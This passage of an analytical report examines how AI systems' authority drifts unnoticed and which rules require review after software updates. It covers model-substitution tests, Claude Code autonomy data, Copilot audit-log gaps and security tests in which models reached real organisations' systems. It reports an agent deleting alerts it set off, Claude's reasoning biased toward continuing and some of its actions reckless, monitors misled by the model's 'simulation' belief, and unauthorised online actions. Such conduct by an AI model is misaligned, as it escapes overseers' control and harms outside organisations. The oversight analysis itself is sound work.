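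*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. At one, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official versions. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model from the limits of its knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. With only 16 checks, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

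*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could defeat many tests by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Prompts that resemble the customer's ordinary work are harder to recognise, but they cost more. A provider could also use a cheaper model for only some requests, which would make its answers harder to distinguish from the genuine model's. A passed test is therefore weak evidence if the provider might be dishonest. Most companies are more likely to be dealing with an honest provider that didn't think a change was worth announcing, and cheap tests are adequate for that case.

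### What a change test misses

A change test can't identify the cause of a change. A faster inference system, a new safety filter and a different model can all produce the same positive result. None of them necessarily gives the system more operating authority. The GPT-4o update, for example, would probably have produced a positive result without adding any.

The test can also miss an increase in an agent's authority. In October 2026, OpenAI added skills for creating and editing spreadsheets, presentations and Word documents to the sandboxes it hosts for customers' agents. A test that sends prompts directly to the model would find no difference if the model itself had not changed. It would also miss an administrator giving an agent's account access to another folder. Testing the finished product might reveal a new tool, since the tool's description often becomes part of the model's instructions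 and may affect its answers, but a customer shouldn't depend on this.

Some changes affect an approval without changing what the model writes or does, as when GitHub began keeping chat data for longer. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI extended its default prompt caching time to 24 hours for customers without a zero-data-retention arrangement. Customers could learn of this from the changelog, but not by testing the model's answers.

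A change test is still useful as a trigger for review, because it can detect changes that the provider never announced. If it detects one, the company may now be using a different model from the one it tested, and that model may use the same tools differently. The company can look for an explanation in the provider's changelog, ask the provider if there is none, and repeat its own tests on the tasks that matter. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend their method for this purpose, as a cheap, constant check that prompts a more thorough investigation. The company has to check tools and permissions separately, even if the test detects no change.

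## Usage records: how much authority agents have in practice

Employees can start letting an agent act more freely without any update to the product. Suppose 100 employees use the hypothetical writing assistant, which asks before sending each email but offers a box marked "don't ask again". In January, 10 have ticked the box. By June, 60 have, because the assistant's emails have been fine. The company's approval form still reads "a person approves every email", and neither the vendor nor an administrator has changed anything. But most users now let the assistant send email by itself, so its operating authority has drifted. The company has to look at how people use the product to find this out, because a test that compares a model's answers can't show it.

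### How Claude Code users supervise the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has detailed figures on this behaviour from late 2025 and early 2026. They come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it studied individual tool calls there, such as running a command or sending a message.

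Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This rise had no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the product and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, which may have lowered the figure, and people may also have gone back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

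By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. People with fewer than 50 sessions nevertheless used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. A company that wrote "a person approves every action" on its form would have described the default setting correctly, but not the way many people use the product.

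Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which requires some attention to what Claude is doing. But interrupting is a weaker control than approving each step, because the user has to notice the problem in time and can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

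Experience may not explain the whole difference. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Tracking the same people from their first session would help separate the two explanations.

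Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. A new model that asked fewer questions would work alone for longer, even if its permissions stayed the same.

### How many actions were risky or irreversible

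Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API and had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each from 1 to 10. It then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. The vast majority were low-risk. The riskiest groups involved security, financial transactions and medical information, though Anthropic thinks many of these were tests.

| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls |
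|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% |
| A person is involved, simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person is involved, most complex tasks | 67% |
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% |

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings and found that Claude sometimes rated a person as involved when no one was. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

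The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of agents or jobs. If an agent makes 124 reversible edits and then emails a customer in each job, its rate is 0.8% even though it does something irreversible every time. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test a change and reverse it, so the rate may not be similar for agents at a hospital or a bank.

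### The limits of a vendor's own study

Anthropic sells the agents it studied and used its own model for the ratings, and privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. It acknowledges most of these limits. It also advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

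The rise in interruptions gives this advice some support. But Anthropic doesn't report whether sessions with automatic approval did more damage than those with manual approval, which would be much better evidence. Anthropic also sells agents, so it would benefit commercially from the rule it recommends.

Some outside commentators agree with Anthropic about approvals. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argues on his blog that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. He was discussing Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it runs, much as in GitHub's assisted permissions. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code. That figure isn't in Anthropic's February post. Like an override rate in hiring, it doesn't show whether people read what they approved.

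Independent measurements are harder to find. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also sorts coding agents by the length of their turns and the amount of human involvement, so the method can be used outside Anthropic. But testing Anthropic's own figures would require access to its data. METR obtained such access in 2026 to study how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. It concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a good reason to want an outside check on the autonomy figures, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

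### What an action record should contain

A deployer doesn't have to rely on the vendor's averages if it keeps its own record of each action. For an email from the writing assistant, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The assistant's own account, acting for an employee in sales | Whether the agent or the employee acted, and with whose access |
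| Tool | Send email | Whether the form lists this kind of action |
| Target | The recipient's address and the attached file | Whether company data went outside |
| Approval | Standing permission from 3 March; no click for this email | Whether a person approved this particular action |
| Software version | Product release, model and settings in force | Whether behaviour changed after an update |

The record also needs the time, the result and a number that links all the steps of one task. Without that number, the company could see single actions but couldn't follow a whole task, which is the same difficulty Anthropic has with its API.

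The approval field needs the most care. If it contains only "approved", a reviewer can't tell whether an employee read the email, ticked a box three months earlier or let a model decide. The identity field can also mislead, because the log may attribute an agent's actions to the employee whose login it used.

With these fields, the company in the example could count the emails sent without a click each month and see the number rise between January and June. It could also compare the weeks before and after an update. The agent must not be able to edit the record, because it might delete entries. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex deleted the alerts it had set off.

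Even a complete usage log records only the authority an agent has used. If an agent could delete the whole shared drive but never has, the log won't show that it could. The company therefore has to compare the log with the agent's permissions, and the log has to be complete.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can answer questions from a company's documents. Each time it reads one, the company's audit log should record the document. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the software company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the log reflecting the access, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, asking for a summary without a link to the document was enough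 to leave an empty entry.

Korman found the flaw by chance. He warned that a malicious employee could use it to view sensitive files unnoticed, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*. An ordinary employee could also have triggered it unknowingly by asking for a summary in the wrong form.

Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August, but chose not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Korman published his findings after Microsoft told him it would not notify them. heise online reports that Microsoft had known about the flaw for months. Korman discovered it only about six weeks before the fix, so if heise online is right, Microsoft knew about it before he did.

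On 22 August Tony Redmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, wrote that the records now contained details of the SharePoint files Copilot used for its answers. (SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing shared documents.) Fixing new entries does not by itself restore earlier missing ones. A company investigating a leak that autumn might have searched the log for everyone who had seen a certain file in July, and could have cleared the person responsible because no entry existed. Customers who had not seen Korman's article or the news reports had no reason to doubt the log.

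Copilot's permissions probably stayed the same throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed the flaw. A customer could have found it by asking Copilot about a test file in several ways and checking for an entry each time.

### Test environments with an open internet connection

A complete log is also of little use if everyone who can read it relies on a wrong description of the agent's access. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had entered real organisations' systems during a security test. Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, supplied the environments for all of these tests. The models had to find information hidden on a simulated network.

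| Developer | When it disclosed the incidents | When they happened | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September | January 2026 onwards | Three in the first account; unnamed third parties in the fourth incident |
| Meta | 5 August | Not stated | One |
| Google | 18 September | May 2026 | Three |

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither knew about the connection.

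The models therefore had far more authority than the testers had classified them as having, although nobody intended the understatement. The mistake also affected the safeguards. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that come with its released models to measure what the models could do, which it notes is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

Meta described the same cause. Its spokesperson told Gold that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Straits Times, citing a report by The Information, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Meta promised a full account once it had finished investigating.

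Google did not confirm that Gemini had accessed three external computers during a test until The Wall Street Journal reported the incidents. Irregular told the newspaper that Gemini was not supposed to be able to go online, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google learned of the incidents in July, about two months after they happened, and does not regard them as misalignment, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google says Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases.

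The developers shared a supplier, Irregular, so their three disclosures do not amount to three independent failures. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario in which a fictional company's name matched a real internet domain. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

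It is also unclear what the two sides had agreed. Irregular writes that the internet access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes need it. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically have internet access. Someone at Irregular may have considered an internet connection normal while Anthropic was telling its models they had none.

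### Why the open connection went unnoticed

The models rarely used the connection. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its tests often have to finish within 48 to 72 hours, and the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack because the model is supposed to attack something. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions either.

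Only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face did Anthropic begin its own review, on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified the three incidents the next day. Anthropic's models had an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a closed environment. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

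Checking the connection itself would have been much easier. A tester could have tried to open an outside website from one of the affected machines and seen at once that the description was wrong, whether or not a model had ever gone online. Anthropic agrees that it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to monitor the logs during the tests. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, recommends blocking outside connections by default and logging every attempt. Such a log would be easier to check than a long account of a model's work because it would contain a plain fact about each connection.

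Anthropic's first search also left out some transcripts because the company didn't realise they came from machines with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The earliest known incident had therefore happened about six months before anyone discovered the open connection. In September Anthropic reported that it had since searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

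The wider investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on those statements. It found that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards the conclusion that let it continue, and that some of its actions were reckless. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

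Claude's statements could also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. They would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one with nothing real at stake. An agent's written account of its surroundings is therefore a poor substitute for a record of the systems it contacted.

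Closing the connection would not prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The testers knew what access the model had but misjudged what it would do with it.

Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, and to check its scenarios again before every run. Repeated checks are needed because a company name that is fictional when Irregular writes a test may belong to a real business by the time a model attempts it.

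## Rules that require a new review when software changes

Irregular chose to recheck its test scenarios before every run. Carmakers and medical device companies often have no such choice, because they need official approval to sell a product, and the approval covers the version the authority reviewed. Regulators in both industries therefore had to decide which software updates need a new review. The EU has written similar rules for AI systems, and the US government is trying to add some to its purchasing contracts.

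| Rule | What counts as a relevant change | Who judges it | Who has to be told | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: UN Regulation No. 156 | One that affects an approved system or adds a function | The manufacturer, using a process that an authority has audited | The approval authority, if the change affects the approval; the car's user | A software number stored in the car |
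| Medical devices: FDA change control plan | A significant one that the plan doesn't cover | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer applies it | The FDA, for changes outside the plan; users, through the labelling | The FDA's public summary of the device |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned one that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Usually the provider | An outside assessor in some cases | An entry in an EU database |
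| US federal purchasing: memorandum M-25-22 | A new AI feature | The vendor, under its contract | The agency that bought the product | Very little |

### Cars: linking the software to its approval

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs "type approval" for each model. An authority checks the design against technical regulations, and the carmaker can then sell any number of cars built to that design. Software updates complicate this because they can change a car years after its sale. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains in slides about the rules that manufacturers wanted to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road.

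UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), usually called R156, requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system. (UNECE is the United Nations commission through which countries agree on vehicle rules.) This is a set of company procedures rather than a computer program. For each update, the manufacturer has to:

1. identify the software and hardware involved, the cars that will receive the update, and any other systems that depend on the updated one
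2. confirm that the update is compatible with those cars
3. assess whether it affects a type-approved system, for example by changing a value on which the approval relied
4. assess whether it adds, alters or enables a function that was missing or switched off when the authority approved the car
5. apply for an extended or new approval if the old one no longer covers the car
6. tell the user what the update is for and which functions it changes, and keep a record of the assessment.

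Step 4 is close to a legal test for drift. It covers functions that an update enables, so a carmaker can't avoid the test by selling a car with a dormant feature and switching it on a year later. The test also doesn't depend on the level of automation, so an update to a system like Tesla's could need a new approval even if the system stayed at Level 2.

The manufacturer makes these assessments itself. The authority oversees them mainly by auditing the management system and issuing a certificate that lasts up to three years, and it can also ask for the records. R156 applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air (itemis, *UNECE R156*, a software vendor's guide).

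Approved software can also carry an RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The "X" stands for the number of the UN regulation concerned. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which UN Regulation No. 79 covers. The identifier for steering software begins with "RX79" and continues with the manufacturer's own number for the software. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval records. A manufacturer that doesn't store the number in the car has to declare the software versions to the authority instead.

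R156 requires a new software identification number (RXSWIN) only when a change leads to an extended or new approval. Suppose a carmaker releases two updates to its steering software. One recognises worn lane markings more reliably and stays within the limits of the existing approval, so the number can stay the same. The other lets the car change lanes by itself, which it couldn't do before, so the manufacturer has to get the approval extended and give the software a new RXSWIN. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management System* recommends a unique number for every software version, which would be more informative but goes beyond the regulation.

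An unchanged RXSWIN therefore shows only that the manufacturer didn't think the car needed a new approval, not that the software is the same. If the manufacturer wrongly decided that a new function was minor, the mistake wouldn't show in the number. Car owners also can't learn much from the number without the approval records. In April 2026 a UN working group was still discussing how to apply the RXSWIN across vehicle regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks such negotiations.

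The US has no type approval, so carmakers certify their own cars and can release updates without asking the regulator first. This is one reason federal officials have mostly examined Tesla's software after crashes.

### China's rules on driver-assistance updates

China tightened its own rules in February 2025 with a joint notice from its industry ministry and market regulator. Carmakers must test over-the-air updates adequately and file them with the ministry before release, and they may not use updates to conceal defects. If an update repairs a safety defect, the carmaker must treat it as a recall and file a recall plan with the market regulator. Updates that add automated driving at Level 3 or above need the ministry's approval.

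In April 2025 the ministry also told carmakers not to use their customers to test driver assistance, and to update it less often. Tesla's 2020 beta would probably have conflicted with this instruction.

The Chinese filing requirement reduces the manufacturer's discretion. Under R156, the authority may never hear about an update that the manufacturer considers minor, whereas the Chinese ministry should at least have a record of it. But the filing relies on the manufacturer's description of the update, and officials who receive many filings may not test the software themselves.

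### Medical devices: changes the FDA approves in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the US ordinarily needs new permission from the FDA before significantly changing it. This requirement suits AI poorly because a manufacturer may want to retrain its software every few months as it collects more data. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the manufacturer can then make the preapproved changes without separate authorisation for each.

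The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
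- an assessment of their impact, including their risks and benefits.

A hypothetical program examines brain scans and moves possible strokes to the top of the radiologist's list. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanner models. The protocol requires each new version to find at least 92% of strokes and flag no more than 10% of healthy patients, in a test on 500 scans with a stroke and 1,500 without. After retraining, the new version finds 470 of the strokes (94%) and wrongly flags 120 healthy patients (8%). This change is within the plan, so the manufacturer can release the new version without going back to the FDA.

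The manufacturer then adds a feature that recommends whether to give the patient a clot-dissolving drug. The feature isn't in the plan and gives the software a new use, so the manufacturer needs a new submission however accurate the feature is. The plan also wouldn't allow the release of a retrained version that found only 455 strokes (91%). It covers retraining, but that result falls short of the limit the manufacturer agreed with the FDA.

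The plan mostly settles what counts as significant before the manufacturer has a finished update to sell. In the stroke example, the thresholds are 92% and 10%, and an FDA inspector could check the manufacturer's test records against them. California's SB 53, by comparison, leaves AI developers to write their own rules for retesting.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality records. Users should be able to learn from the labelling that a device has a plan and what has changed under it. The FDA's public summary should also describe the plan, but may not include the results for each later version.

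A hospital shouldn't let the FDA's approval of a plan replace its own approval of each update. A new version may meet the plan's limits when tested on the manufacturer's scans and still do worse on the hospital's older scanners. These plans also cover only medical devices, not the many AI scribes in the US that fall outside device law.

### The EU AI Act: providers that exempt themselves

The AI Act imposes its main obligations on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), however, a provider (the Act's term for the vendor) can decide that its system poses no significant risk because it only does one of the following:

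- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The conditions depend on what the system "is intended" to do. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider therefore can't rely on a manual that describes a narrow use if it advertises a broader one. British regulators take a similar approach to scribes.

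A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption can't apply to it. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict their performance at work. Software that scores job applicants would probably count as profiling, so its vendor couldn't claim the exemption by calling the score "preparatory". A tool that only converts résumés into a standard format might still be exempt.

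The provider alone decides whether its system is exempt from high-risk classification, writes down its reasons before selling the system, and has to show them to the authorities only on request. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on this classification by February 2026 but produced only a draft that summer. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns providers that the exemption may be narrower than many of them expect.

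### What the 2026 amendments left of registration

A provider that exempts its system still has to register it in a public EU database before selling it. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty but deletes two items from the required information.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* reproduces the original list. One deleted item was a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and the other was the list of EU countries where it was available. The provider still has to give its name, the system's name and status, the intended purpose, and the condition in Article 6(3) on which it relies.

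A job applicant or journalist can therefore still find out that a vendor calls its hiring tool "preparatory", but no longer why. The reasons are the part most likely to reveal an understatement. An outsider could have compared the summary with the vendor's sales material and complained to a regulator about any contradiction. Outsiders can still make some of that comparison using the tool's intended purpose. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but they have to suspect a problem first.

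The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

It is less clear when providers must start registering exempted systems. The amendments postpone Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, but the registration article is in Section 5. However, the self-assessment that exempts a system is in Section 1, so providers presumably do not have to register its result before December 2027.

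High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose two companies start selling similar hiring tools, one in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The January product must meet all the requirements immediately, while the November product can stay outside them for years if its vendor avoids significant design changes or convinces itself that its changes aren't significant.

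### When a modification is "substantial"

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It may need another after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Like the FDA, the EU treats changes more leniently if the provider planned them in advance. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, but for most Annex III uses the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A vendor of hiring software could write a broad plan, approve it, and later conclude that an update falls within it. A regulator might disagree, but only after the update has reached employers.

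The definition also fits exempted systems badly, because they never had a conformity assessment to compare an update against. If a résumé formatter starts ranking applicants, its intended purpose has changed and the old exemption no longer covers it. The Act requires the provider to document its Article 6(3) assessment before the system goes on the market and to keep the database entry up to date, but it sets no date for checking the assessment again. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper on systems that change frequently, reports that the Commission was also preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission could make them more useful by telling providers to repeat the Article 6(3) assessment whenever an update adds a function.

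A change to software outside the high-risk uses usually has no consequences under these rules. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's advice service, writes that "in principle, the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications". The hypothetical writing assistant isn't a hiring tool or a medical device, so Article 6 would not have required a new review after its update.

### When the customer becomes responsible

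A deployer can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If the company with the writing assistant starts using it to rank job applicants, the company has changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, the company then becomes the system's provider, with the same obligations as a vendor of hiring software. A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk or puts its own name on one.

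The company would then need information that only the original vendor has. Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the vendor must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

But a vendor can avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough. This is fair to a vendor that never intended its writing assistant for hiring, since it could otherwise face demands for documents from thousands of customers. But the employer still has the provider's obligations, with no right to the information it needs to meet them. Its only safe course is to stop using the assistant for hiring. The employer may not even realise that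 anything has changed, because a recruiter can start pasting résumés into the assistant without any update or purchase.

### US federal purchasing: notice of new AI features

A large customer can set contract conditions that the law doesn't impose. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, which tells federal agencies how to buy AI. The memorandum asks agencies to have vendors notify them before adding new AI enhancements, features or components to a product under contract.

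Of the four rules, only this one would clearly have covered the writing assistant's update, because a new send button is a new feature whether or not it makes the product high-risk or affects anyone's safety. The memorandum binds agencies rather than vendors, so a vendor owes notice only if its contract with the agency requires it. The contract should also specify who receives the notice and how far in advance. Otherwise a vendor could argue that a line in its weekly release notes was enough. Notice alone doesn't give the agency a right to refuse the feature, and outsiders will rarely see the notice.

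The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has been trying to write standard terms for AI and published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the draft included requirements on change management and performance and would have overridden a vendor's commercial terms on AI. A vendor could then have had trouble relying on commercial terms that let it change its product at any time.

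GSA soon postponed the clause to a later update of its contracts and gave the public until 3 April to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June it proposed a revised clause, with a narrower title that refers to safeguarding data in large language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the revised requirements as covering data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to contractors, including an exception for trade secrets in the documentation vendors must provide and a chance to correct a breach before GSA ends the contract.

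The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). An agency that wants notice of new features should therefore negotiate its own term rather than wait for GSA's. Even if GSA adopts the revised clause, it may be poorly suited to controlling what an agent can do, because it focuses on data. For example, a feature that lets an assistant send email could leave the storage and ownership of government data unchanged.

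### Whether reviews delay security fixes

Vendors can reasonably object that reviews delay the updates customers most need. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, each day of review leaves customers exposed. A slow process can also discourage ordinary improvements, such as better detection of worn lane markings.

R156 lets the manufacturer release an update without the authority's permission if the update doesn't affect the car's approval. The company could release a patch for the car's internet connection as soon as it has tested the patch and recorded its assessment. A repair that changes how the approved brakes perform may have to wait, which is sensible because a faulty brake update could be more dangerous than the flaw it was meant to fix.

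The FDA handles planned improvements through the change control plan. Under its 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer generally doesn't need a new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. Similarly, under the AI Act, a patch that doesn't affect compliance or intended purpose isn't a substantial modification. The Act's grace period is harder to defend, because a vendor with an older hiring tool may put off a thorough redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer, to avoid bringing the product under the full rules.

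M-25-22 calls only for notice, so it need not delay a vendor much, and a contract could allow notice after the fact for an urgent patch. China's system allows more delay than the others because the carmaker must file before releasing an update, though the delay may be short if the ministry handles filings quickly. Data on how long reviews and filings take, and on how many attacks or accidents happen in the meantime, would show whether the objection about delay matters much in practice.

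These exceptions all depend on the vendor describing the update accurately. A release called "security improvements" may also contain a new agent, and a customer who needs the patch then has to install both. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with digital elements and applies in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A company outside the EU could ask for the same term in its contracts, and could then install patches immediately while it reviews the new features.

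## Why documents understate and updates escape review: the cases compared

The rules on cars, medical devices and high-risk AI rely on vendors to describe their products and updates accurately. The table compares the main cases in which a description was inaccurate or disputed.

| Case | What the vendor or deployer claimed | What the system could do | What changed it | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
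| GitHub Copilot | It suggests code (2021) | Carry out an assigned task alone and submit the result for review | Updates, new defaults, developers' choice of permission mode | Administrators who read the release notes and checked their settings |
| Tesla's FSD | Level 2: the driver supervises | Drive through cities, with a driver ready to intervene | Software updates | Tesla, from its fleet data |
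| Workday | Employers make the hiring decisions | Grade applicants and, according to the plaintiffs, reject some automatically | Employers' settings, and how many applications recruiters open | Employers, from their own records |
| AI scribes in Australia | They only summarise notes | Propose diagnoses and treatments, in some products | New functions, in at least some products | Doctors who used them |
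| GPT-5.3-Codex | It has not shown long-range autonomy | Unknown, because OpenAI had no robust test | Nothing; the dispute was about the first classification | OpenAI, or testers with its cooperation |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Nothing; OpenAI did not announce the update in advance | Flatter users and support their delusions | Further training | Users, within days |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | It has no internet access | Enter real organisations' systems | An open connection that neither company knew about | Either company, by trying to open an outside website |
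| Claude Code | It asks before each file change or command (the default) | Work with full automatic approval | Users' choices | Anthropic, and companies that logged approvals |

"No internet access" was false from the start, "suggests code" was true in 2021, and "Level 2" is arguably still true. One cause is unlikely to explain all of these, but five plausible explanations each fit some of them.

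### A lower class costs the vendor less

A lower classification exempted Tesla from California's permit and public reporting requirements, and it keeps simple AI scribes outside medical-device law. As OpenAI reads its own framework, a lower classification also let the company use GPT-5.3-Codex internally without extra safeguards. Workday has a better defence against discrimination claims if its customers make all the decisions.

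These vendors therefore had a motive to choose the lower class, but that doesn't prove they acted on it. No public document in these cases shows a vendor choosing a lower class to save money. The closest evidence is Holden Karnofsky's remark about pressure at Anthropic to find its models less capable, though he did not think the pressure had led to unreasonable decisions. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest class for cyber risk despite the extra obligations.

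The cost explanation doesn't fit GitHub, which advertised Copilot's growing independence as an improvement, or Irregular's tests, where Anthropic gained nothing by wrongly believing the machines were offline.

### The vendor does not know what the system can do

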